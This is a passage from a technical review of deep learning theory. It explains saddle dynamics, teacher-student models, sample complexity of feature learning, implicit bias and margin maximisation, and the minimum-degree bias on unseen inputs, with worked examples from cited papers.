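Here λ is the variance of the inputs along that component and T is their total variance. Suppose N = 31 and the two variances are 4 and 1. On average, the network's slope is then 93 percent of the true slope along the first component (31 × 4/133) and 84 percent along the second (31/37). Because the scaling is fixed in the weights, the formula implies that if the variance along the first component doubled in new sequences, the network's slope there would average 186 percent of the true one, whereas exact least-squares regression would not overestimate it.

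This comes close to deriving a whole mechanism from the data and the training rule. However, Yedi Zhang and other colleagues had already analysed the same network in detail, so the derivation was also a check against a known answer. The network is also much simpler than a real transformer. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that tractable analyses usually need simplified attention, and that treating each head separately can hide how heads interact during training.

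### Deep networks and the limits of proof

Alternating gradient flows cover only two layers of weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how deeper ReLU networks escape the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Near this saddle, the weights' relative proportions settle much faster than their overall size grows. The network then leaves along an escape direction, in which all the weights grow in fixed proportion. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest escape direction the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the leading singular value is larger than any other by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4).

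That factor is only 2 at layer 16 and 4 at layer 256. More exactly, the theorem says that the share of a layer's squared singular values outside the leading one is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c)

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed. The bound drops below 100 percent only after layer 81c², so for networks of ordinary depth the evidence has to come from experiments. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, Bantzis and colleagues found that one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second one appeared towards the end of training.

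Bantzis and colleagues also found an exception, using eight points evenly spaced on a circle with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A direction that uses four neurons and has rank two in the first layer has speed 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to find it. The first stage of a deep network can therefore add more than one unit's worth of structure. They suggest measuring complexity instead by the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the whole function can pass between input and output. They conjecture that this rank rises from one saddle to the next, but they prove a result only for the first escape.

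Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles of deep networks, where some neurons have zero weights. They prove that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays nearby while its small weights remain small and converge in direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle of the same type, but they don't prove this step. They based a training method on the pattern, which adds neurons with carefully chosen weights and retrains the network after each addition.

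Proofs of the complete path, from tiny weights to the final solution, exist for only a few kinds of network. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues listed only one, the diagonal linear network. Martin and colleagues have since given a proof for two-layer linear networks, and *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) gives one for ReLU networks whose training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. In that ReLU case, each saddle has a rank one higher than the last. For less artificial data, the results cover only part of the path. For example, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that two neurons with small, balanced starting weights first turn to the same direction and then grow together until they are close to a saddle.

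### Does "few units" separate one algorithm from another?

The number of units is a precise measure of simplicity, but it depends on the architecture as much as on the algorithm. One quadratic neuron can compute x² exactly, while a ReLU network can only approximate it and needs more kinks for a closer fit. Layers can matter too. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. These networks learned faster when the connection bypassed more layers, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero.

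Even in a fixed architecture, the effective width does not determine most of the mechanism. A linear network with ten modes, for example, has 120 saddles of effective width three, one for each choice of three modes. With whitened inputs, the singular values determine which of these saddles training visits. Zhang and colleagues describe the general case as an open problem.

The number of pathways sometimes predicts the wrong mechanism. In the XOR test of Jarvis and colleagues, the linear solution had two pathways and the XOR solution had four, yet below the crossover ReLU networks learned the XOR solution because it was faster. Its four pathways are equally strong and can grow at the same time, just as a linear network with equal singular values learns all its modes in one jump. Speed of growth seems to be more basic than the number of pathways, and it favours solutions with few units only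 when the units grow one after another.

For modular addition with p = 5, the 72-degree and 144-degree rotations need the same number of neurons, so we can't use neuron count to predict which one a network will learn. Based on neuron count, a network should learn either rotation rather than a lookup table, which presumably needs many more neurons when p is large. But without weight decay, Wang and colleagues' network memorised its examples. The saddle theory has no term for weight decay because it describes gradient flow on the training loss alone.

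## What do teacher-student models predict about the features a network finds?

To study what each unit in a network detects, theorists use teacher-student models, in which one network (the student) trains on labels produced by another network with known weights (the teacher). The teacher's hidden neurons are the right features for the task, so theorists can check at any point in training how closely the student's neurons resemble them.

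### A few overlaps in place of thousands of weights

In the standard version, each input x is a list of N independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Both networks have one hidden layer, and the student sees a fresh example at every step. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, describe the student by its overlaps, which physicists call order parameters:

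Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · wₙ* / N

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ / N

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of student neuron i, and wₙ* is that of teacher neuron n. R measures how similar the student's neurons are to the teacher's, and Q measures how similar the student's neurons are to one another. With 784 inputs and four neurons in each network, the student has 3,136 first-layer weights but only 26 overlaps that change during training (16 in R and 10 in Q).

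The overlaps are enough because a neuron's output depends on the input only through the weighted sum w · x/√N. For random inputs, the sums for all the neurons follow a joint normal distribution, and the overlaps are its variances and covariances. The average error therefore depends only on the overlaps and the output weights. Each step changes the overlaps by only about 1/N, so the randomness of individual examples averages out over many steps. The overlaps then follow a closed set of differential equations, in which their current values determine how fast they change.

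Physicists derived these equations heuristically in the 1990s. Goldt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of smooth, bounded neurons, the real overlaps differ from the solution by order 1/√N. In a single training run with N = 784, the error followed the predicted curve closely.

### The plateau before specialisation

David Saad and Sara Solla used the equations in 1995 to explain a long plateau in the training of such networks. During the plateau, every student neuron has about the same overlap with every teacher neuron. Later each student neuron specialises, becoming strongly correlated with a single teacher neuron, and the error drops sharply.

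Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that the plateau is an unstable fixed point of the equations. Small differences between the initial overlaps grow exponentially until the neurons are no longer alike. As in linear networks, starting with smaller values lengthens the plateau only logarithmically. Random initial weights give differences of about 1/√N for N inputs, so going from 100 inputs to 10,000 would double the plateau's length if the growth rate stayed the same. The theory predicts that the student finds the teacher's features, but which neuron learns which feature depends on the random initial weights.

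Attention heads can specialise in the same way. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses heads that must pick out the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. The heads first move together towards the average signal and only later diverge. In an example with 10,000 dimensions, the first phase took about one unit of time and specialisation began at about ten. The paper's equations matched a particular run only when started from that run's own initial overlaps.

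Students do not always specialise, however. When Goldt and colleagues trained students with five neurons on a teacher with two, students with sigmoidal (S-shaped) neurons specialised, but ReLU students did not, and all of their neurons kept some overlap with the teacher's. The choice of nonlinear function therefore affected which features the student learned, even with the same training method.

Nor did training switch off the sigmoidal students' spare neurons. With slightly noisy labels and only the first layer trained, the final error for a small learning rate η was

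(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, M is the number of teacher neurons and L is the number of spare student neurons. Each spare neuron adds more error than a specialised one, because it has nothing to learn and picks up noise. Gradient descent did not remove this unnecessary structure, although the extra error disappeared when the second layer was trained too.

### What makes a feature slow to find

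Some features take far longer to find than others. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, study targets that depend on the input through one hidden direction. Let m be the correlation between the student's direction and the hidden one. A random start gives m of about 1/√N, where the loss is nearly flat. The information exponent k is the degree of the first term that appears when we expand the loss in powers of m. Leaving out constants, m grows at first as

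dm/dt = m^(k−1)

For k = 1, m grows steadily from the start, and for k = 2 it grows exponentially. For k of 3 or more, m stays small for a time of about N^((k−2)/2), and the noise in individual examples also requires reducing the learning rate by the same factor. The number of examples needed is therefore about N for k = 1, N log N for k = 2 and N^(k−1) for larger k, apart from further logarithmic factors. Once m is no longer small, the rest of training needs about N more examples, so for k of 2 or more, nearly all the data are used to find the first trace of the feature.

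A small change to the target can greatly increase the number of examples needed to learn it. Let z be the input's component along the hidden direction. The target z³ correlates with z itself, so its information exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z removes that correlation and gives z³ − 3z, which has an exponent of 3. With N = 1,000, learning z³ takes on the order of a thousand examples, while learning z³ − 3z takes on the order of a million.

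Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to targets with several relevant inputs. Suppose the input is d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the target is a sum of products of a few of these bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The table compares two targets that depend on the same three bits out of d = 100, and it omits constants and logarithmic factors.

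| | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 1 | 3 |
| Training steps, d^max(leap − 1, 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total computing time, d^max(leap, 2) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Computing time is larger than the number of steps because each step calculates a gradient with d components for every neuron.

The difference comes from the strength of the initial signal. With random weights, the gradient from a product of k bits has a correlation of about d^(−(k−1)/2) with each relevant bit. This is about 1 for a single bit but 0.01 for a product of three when d = 100. On the first target, the network learns x₁ quickly. Once the weight on x₁ is large, the product x₁x₂ gives as clear a signal about x₂ as a single bit would, and x₃ follows similarly. On the second target, the network has to find all three bits at once. Methods with fixed features, such as lazy networks, cannot learn the bits one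 at a time, so they need about d³ features and examples for both targets.

Adding a term to the target can therefore make the whole target easier to learn. A product of six bits should take about d⁵ steps, but adding the product of the first three bits as a separate term reduces this to about d². With d = 100, the number of steps falls from about ten billion to about ten thousand.

The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on certain functions of normally distributed inputs. In their simulation, a 300-neuron network learned a four-term target one term at a time, with plateaus whose lengths matched the leaps.

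These exponents apply when the network sees each example once and the loss is the squared error. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how reusing examples or changing the loss can overcome a high information exponent, in which case a different number, the generative exponent, may determine the difficulty. *The Generative Leap* (2025) proves that the generative leap is never larger than the original leap, and *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that it is at most 2 for almost all common targets of this type. Networks that learn modular addition usually see the same examples thousands of times, so the one-pass estimates do not apply to them.

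### Progress that the loss does not show

A single product such as x₁x₂x₃ is also called a sparse parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s among a few hidden bits is even or odd. Guessing only some of the hidden bits correctly doesn't help, because the product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 small network designs on parities of two to four bits among up to 30. Every design found the hidden bits within 100,000 steps from some random starts, but not from all of them. Nearly all showed a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error.

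The network does not seem to find the right bits by random search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first few tries, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The timing also depended mostly on the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights had similar loss curves even when trained on different examples.

Barak and colleagues explain the plateau by a gradient that is persistently, but only slightly, larger for the relevant bits than for the others. A simplified network shows how this difference can increase the relevant weights with little effect on the loss at first. Suppose the input has three parts with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies together three weighted sums, one for each part. If the three relevant weights all equal w, then while the output is small they grow as dw/dt = w², the equation that also describes the heads in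 linear attention. Starting from 0.01, w reaches 0.1 at t = 90 and 1 at t = 99. At t = 90 the weights have grown tenfold, but the output's average agreement with the right answer, w³, is still only 0.001, so the loss has hardly changed.

They prove that an idealised network of this kind spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent, which is close to guessing. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has made no progress towards a new feature. For small problems, the number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n, the total number of bits, but it grew faster for larger ones.

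### Matching tokens by position or by meaning

In these examples the target has one set of correct features, and the main uncertainty is when the student finds them. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) study a case with two competing mechanisms. An attention layer mixes the tokens of a sequence in proportions called attention weights, which can depend on the tokens' positions or on their content.

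Each input is a sentence of two tokens, and each token is a random vector of d numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a mixture of both, using the proportions

(1 − ω) × (proportions based on content) + ω × (fixed proportions)

In the first part, the teacher projects both tokens onto a hidden direction Q*, multiplies the projections to get scores, and turns the scores into proportions with a softmax. In the second part, each token always takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from the other. The main example uses ω = 0.3.

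The student is a single attention layer with one trainable vector, Q. Before computing its scores, it adds a fixed vector p to the first token and −p to the second, which marks their positions. If Q lines up with Q*, the student matches tokens by content, which Cui and colleagues call the semantic mechanism. If Q lines up with p, it matches them by position. Suppose, for instance, that the position marks contribute a and −a to the projections and the content contributes nothing. The first token's scores are then a² and −a², and its weight on itself is

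1/(1 + e^(−2a²))

With a = 0.45 this gives 0.6, as in the teacher's fixed part.

Cui and colleagues derived equations for the minima of the training loss when d and the number of examples n are both very large, with results that depend on the ratio α = n/d. They found two important minima. In the positional minimum, Q overlaps with p but not with Q*, and in the semantic minimum, Q overlaps with Q* but not with p. The positional minimum has the lower loss when α is below a threshold α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. The best solution therefore changes abruptly at α_c, and its test error drops noticeably. The threshold is higher when more of the teacher's behaviour is positional. The positional minimum probably has the lower loss when data are scarce because the student already has p but must estimate Q* from examples.

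They also compared the attention layer with a linear model that can only mix tokens in fixed proportions. This position-only model learns the average of the teacher's proportions. Below α_c, it had a lower test error than attention. This is plausible because the attention weights in the positional minimum still vary somewhat with content, in a way unrelated to the teacher. Attention did better only above a second threshold, which was never below α_c in the settings they tested, so it outperformed the linear model only when it had learned the semantic mechanism.

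In experiments with d = 1,000, gradient descent agreed well with the predicted overlaps and errors, but the researchers started it near the minimum they wanted to test. For the semantic minimum, they started from the teacher's own weights. From random weights, gradient descent could reach either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. The theory predicts which mechanism fits a given amount of data best, but not which one training will find. The derivation also relies on a convergence assumption that they did not prove.

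### Following the path from a random start

In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) follow training on a closely related two-token task, with a fresh example at every step. The student's overlaps with the semantic and positional directions both start near zero, at a saddle. The loss's curvature there determines which overlap grows first. For some values of ω, training goes to the positional minimum even though the semantic one has lower loss.

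For one version of the teacher, they predicted that training would switch from the semantic to the positional mechanism at ω of about 0.64. They then ran training 64 times at each of several values of ω, with d = 1,000. The share of runs that ended at the semantic minimum changed around the predicted value, and did so more sharply for larger d. They thus predicted in advance which of two rival mechanisms training would select, and the prediction is correct in cases where picking the minimum with the lowest loss would give the wrong answer.

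Position marks can also speed up early learning. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that adding them never raises the information exponent. In one case the exponent falls from 4 to 2, which reduces the number of examples needed to leave the saddle from about d³ to about d log² d. But the marks can create new minima, so the student may learn something sooner and end with a different mechanism.

### A copying task

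In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) apply similar methods to an algorithmic task in which one layer of attention must output the previous token at each position. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the number of training sequences and a preference for small weights, rather than following the network through training. They use the task's symmetry to reduce the possible patterns to combinations of attending equally to every position and attending only to the previous one.

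With softmax attention, the predicted pattern jumps from equal attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, it shifts gradually from equal attention to copying. Networks trained with Adam matched both predictions. All the softmax runs reached the predicted solution, but for linear attention the researchers reported only the runs that reached the best minimum. The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with sequence length L, roughly as L ln² L for softmax attention, and experiments agreed.

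Lavie and colleagues argue that observable quantities show no sign of a jump like the one in softmax attention before it occurs. This is consistent with the sparse-parity results, because the jump appears when we compare networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas the hidden progress in sparse parity happens within a single training run.

### The distance from algorithmic tasks

The assumptions are less realistic for some tasks than for others. Random inputs are a natural choice for sparse parity and copying. But modular addition with p = 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and networks are usually trained on a fixed sample of them, so equations that assume endless fresh examples do not apply directly.

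The known teacher is a more serious limitation. It gives the student a definite set of features to find, but in modular addition, rotations at many frequencies work equally well. A theorist who chose a teacher with Fourier features would be assuming much of what the theory should predict. The copying analysis has a milder form of this problem, because the previous-token pattern was one of its two ingredients from the start.

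Assuming a very large input dimension seems to be less of a problem, since many predictions already work well with about 1,000 inputs. Large numbers of neurons are harder to handle. Zhou and colleagues let the width grow in proportion to the input dimension. They found that before specialisation, two order parameters, for the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, are enough to describe what the student learns. They can still estimate when specialisation begins, but found no small closed set of equations for what happens next.

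Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, find a similar difficulty for large attention matrices. A few numbers determine the loss, but the training path depends on an infinite series of other quantities, which they approximate by truncating it. The path also depends on how the network stores the attention matrix S. Training the entries of S directly can leave the network stuck at its uninformative starting point. If the network stores a matrix W and computes S = WWᵀ, it escapes under mild conditions after about d² log d examples.

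Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to report how many times each token occurs in a sequence. By temporarily freezing parts of the network, they obtained a positional solution and a semantic one, both with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Both solutions stayed almost unchanged when the researchers unfroze all the weights and continued training. Their two-token theory does not cover this network, so it cannot predict which solution ordinary training would reach.

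## Which of the solutions that fit the data does training end at?

When several solutions have zero training loss, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. Its tendency to favour some solutions without explicit instruction is called implicit bias. A model with two weights, trained on one example, is enough to show it.

### One equation, two answers

Suppose a linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and answer 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 1).

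In the first case, gradient descent trains w₁ and w₂ directly, starting from zero. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights keep the form (c, 2c). The only point of this form that fits the data is (0.2, 0.4). It is also the solution closest to the start, with the smallest sum of squares (0.2, compared with 0.25 for (0, 0.5)).

The argument extends to any number of weights and examples. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) explains that, in the one-layer case, the total change in the weights is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a running total of the errors on that example. Of all the solutions that fit the data, only the one nearest the starting weights differs from them by such a sum.

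Now compute the same linear function with a two-layer diagonal network. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a version with

w₁ = p₁² − m₁² and w₂ = p₂² − m₂²

All four trainable weights start at α, so w₁ and w₂ again start at zero. Under gradient flow, each trainable weight grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its input. For the example above this gives

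w₁ = 2α² sinh(g) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2g)

where sinh(g) = (e^g − e^(−g))/2, and g rises from zero until w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. If α is large, g stays small, sinh(g) is close to g, and the weights keep the ratio 1 to 2. If α is small, g has to become large, and by then the exponential growth has put w₂ far ahead.

| Initial scale α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

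As α shrinks, the end point approaches (0, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution that fits the data (0.5, compared with 0.6 for (0.2, 0.4)). On the new input (1, 0), the directly trained model outputs 0.2, while the network with tiny initial weights outputs almost exactly 0. Both models can represent the same functions, and they have the same training data and loss.

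Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result for this network. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution that minimises

Q(w) = α² × [q(w₁/α²) + q(w₂/α²) + …]

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q is close to z²/4, so training with a large α ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q grows like |z| ln|z|, so training with a tiny α ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. These limits are the lazy and rich regimes, respectively, and here the regime determines the final function as well as the path to it.

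The rich limit can be hard to reach. Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest sum of squares, but getting close to the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small α. If the training input were (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the weights on the two inputs would grow at almost the same rate, like modes of nearly equal strength in a linear network. An α of 0.01 would then still leave w₁ at about 0.29, and bringing w₁ down to 0.007 would take an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹².

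The difference matters most when few inputs are relevant. If only r of the d inputs matter, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values predicts new data well after about r ln d examples, while the one with the smallest sum of squares needs a number of examples proportional to d.

### The margin in classification

Training with the squared error can end at finite weights, but the usual classification loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1 and the network's answer is the sign of its output f(x). The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right, and the margin of a training set is the smallest margin among its examples. The logistic loss for an example with margin q is ln(1 + e^(−q)), or about e^(−q) when q is large.

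Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles every margin without changing any answer. What matters is therefore the direction of the weights, and a fair comparison divides the margin by their length. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for their length. After t steps,

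w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder grows far more slowly than ln t. For a single example (1, 2) with label +1, ŵ is (0.2, 0.4), the same point as before.

This is because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−q), where q is its margin. An example with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. As the weights grow, only the examples with the smallest margins still affect the gradient much, and the weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines ŵ. The starting weights do not affect this limit, whereas they do affect the limit under squared error.

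Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's sum) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the margin by the length of the weight vector to the power L. Once the loss is low enough that every training answer is right, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

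minimise |θ|² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

In other words, no tiny change to the weights reduces their norm to first order while keeping the margins at 1 or more. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky later showed that the weights do settle on a single direction.

### Why the margin need not be the largest possible

For a linear classifier, the first-order conditions identify the best solution. With more layers, the weights multiply one another, and a point can satisfy the conditions without being the best even among its neighbours. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with the same input (1, 2) and the diagonal network

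f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

Suppose u₁ and v₁ start at 1, and u₂ and v₂ start at 0. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero, so the network only uses the first input. When its weights are scaled to give a margin of 1, their squared length is 2. A network that used only the second input could reach the same margin with a squared length of 1.

The first-order conditions do not capture this. If u₂ and v₂ both rise to a small number h, the margin increases by 2h², so u₁ and v₁ can shrink enough to reduce the squared length by 4h². The new weights add back 2h², leaving a net reduction of 2h², which is second order in h.

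Weights of exactly zero are artificial, and Vardi and colleagues prove that a two-layer diagonal linear network reaches the largest margin if no hidden neuron ends up with a zero input weight. Fully connected linear networks always reach it once they classify the training data correctly. But ReLU networks can fail from ordinary random starts. One example has two hidden neurons and the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. If one neuron starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other starts active on neither, the second never receives a gradient. The first ends up pointing midway between the inputs, and the squares of the network's weights sum to 8 when the margin is 1. If each input had its own neuron, that sum could be as low as about 3.9. When the neurons start in random directions, this case has a probability of about 0.6 percent, so the failure would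 be rare on these data.

The general guarantee has not become much stronger since. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) still states the guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks as convergence to a first-order point. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives first-order results for those two optimisers, with different measures of the weights' length.

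When training reaches the shortest weights, the architecture determines which functions count as simple. Vardi and colleagues summarise results on linear networks by Suriya Gunasekar and others. In fully connected networks, the shortest weights give the linear function whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In two-layer diagonal networks, they give the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. In two-layer convolutional networks with filters as long as the input, they give the one whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours functions made of a few frequencies. Theorists have also used the maximum margin to derive Fourier features for modular addition.

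### How long the limit takes

These theorems describe a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. In the linear case, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) improved the rate to ln t/√t for linear models by taking larger steps as the gradient vanishes.

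Lyu and Li tried a similar remedy, raising the learning rate as the loss fell, on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. With the rising rate, it reached about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before the loss gets that low, so its end point may still depend on the initial weights, even where the limit of training does not.

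Slow changes late in training can still matter. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training error fell only from 0.07 percent to zero. The error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 percent, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose even though the error fell because the weights kept growing, which made the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

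### A predicted rule for unseen inputs

Knowing that a solution has the smallest weights or the largest margin usually isn't enough to predict its output on a new input without further work. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) give the clearest prediction of a whole rule outside the training data, in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Their inputs are lists of bits, each +1 or −1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the product with the most bits. They train on every input in one part of the domain and on none in the rest.

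Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ = 1 in all the training data. The network could then learn x₁x₂, or simply x₂, or any mixture

(1 − a)x₂ + a·x₁x₂

All of these fit perfectly. Training is predicted to end at the minimum-degree solution, which has as little weight as possible on the largest products, then on the next largest, and so on. Here that solution has a = 0, so the learned rule is x₂. When x₁ = −1, the right answer is −x₂, so the network is always wrong.

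The same principle can predict a less obvious rule. Suppose a network learns the majority vote of three people, but the first two never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree solution is then

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

which is right for every combination in the training data. If the first two do vote no and the third votes yes, it gives +1, a yes, although the majority voted no.

The proof for random-features models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output weights are trained, uses the fact that gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With d input bits, a product of k bits makes up only a tiny part of each random feature, so building it takes output weights whose squares sum to order d^k. For d = 100, that sum is about 100 for x₂ and about 10,000 for x₁x₂. The fit with the smallest sum is therefore the one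 of lowest degree. The proof requires a suitable nonlinear function in the first layer. Squaring, for example, gives single bits no advantage over products of two, and ReLU gives a weaker preference for low degree. Abbe and colleagues also prove the result for diagonal and two-layer linear networks learning linear functions, when the starting weights are small (with a further condition on their balance in the two-layer case).

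No proof covers transformers, so the experiments on them were a real test. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had already proposed a low-degree bias for the case of one fixed bit. Abbe and colleagues trained each network ten times per task and calculated the coefficients of the function it learned. They call the coefficient *a* the leakage.

| Network | Agreement with the minimum-degree rule |
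|---|---|
| Random features | Close, with slight leakage |
| Encoder-only transformer (each position attends to all others) | Close |
| Ordinary network with four hidden layers | Partial |
| Wide two-layer network in the rich regime | Partial |
| Causal transformer (each position attends only to itself and earlier ones), no position embeddings | Clear failure in two of eight placements of the relevant bits |
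| Causal transformer with position embeddings | Close in seven of eight placements |

The position embeddings in the last two rows mark each bit's position in the input. Without them, the leakage was 0.55 when the target was the product of the first two of 16 bits and the first bit was fixed. At that leakage, the network's output for x₁ = −1 is −0.1x₂, which has the right sign but is close to zero. When the second bit was fixed instead, the leakage practically disappeared. Abbe and colleagues do not explain why the position of the fixed bit matters. Higher learning rates also increased the leakage in the ordinary and wide two-layer networks.

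Irrelevant inputs also affected which solution the transformer learned. When the target was a product of four bits, one of them fixed, and the input had no other bits, the transformer came close to learning the true product. Adding a few irrelevant bits made it learn the minimum-degree rule again.

The bias also helps explain why networks often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃, but the training inputs contain at most one −1. Then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits perfectly and has degree one, but on (−1, −1, 1) it gives −3 instead of +1. In an experiment with 15 bits, an ordinary network put more weight on small products, and less on the full product, when its training inputs contained fewer −1s.

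By the standard set at the start, this is a strong prediction. It names one rule in advance when other obvious rules fit the same data, and it concerns behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. But it does not cover the circuit that computes the rule, and it depends on how the inputs are encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, replaced bits with numbers that can take more than two values. In one of their examples, the right answer is always 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree rule is the constant 1, but a random-features model with many inputs converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which gives 1.4 when x₁ = 2. Transformers trained on integers sometimes learned the minimum-degree rule and sometimes a higher-degree one.

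Pushkin and colleagues recovered the rule for random features either by making the random first-layer weights extremely small or by encoding the numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle. The simplest such encoding uses the two points +1 and −1.

### When the simplest feature is all a network uses

Degree is a precise measure of simplicity when the inputs are bits, but other data need other measures. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one of its data sets, each example has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to classify every example correctly. A single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes, but along each of the other 49 the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

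Replacing some coordinates with values drawn from other examples shows which coordinates a trained network relied on. Scrambling the first coordinate, the simple one, reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made practically no difference. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit. Networks relied on the simple coordinate even when noise limited its accuracy to 95 percent and the other coordinates still predicted the label perfectly.

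This is compatible with the margin theorems, even though a boundary that used all the coordinates would lie further from the data. The theorems concern the margin relative to the length of the weights, which is not the same as the distance from an example to the boundary. They also guarantee only a first-order point, in a limit that practical training does not reach. Shah and colleagues found that neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed the bias.

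However, the number of pieces cannot fully explain which solution training ends at. In the XOR test of Jarvis and colleagues, ReLU networks did not learn a linear rule when its signal was weak. In the 50-coordinate data set, the simple coordinate ranged from −1 to 1 and gave a strong signal, so that experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of learning speed.

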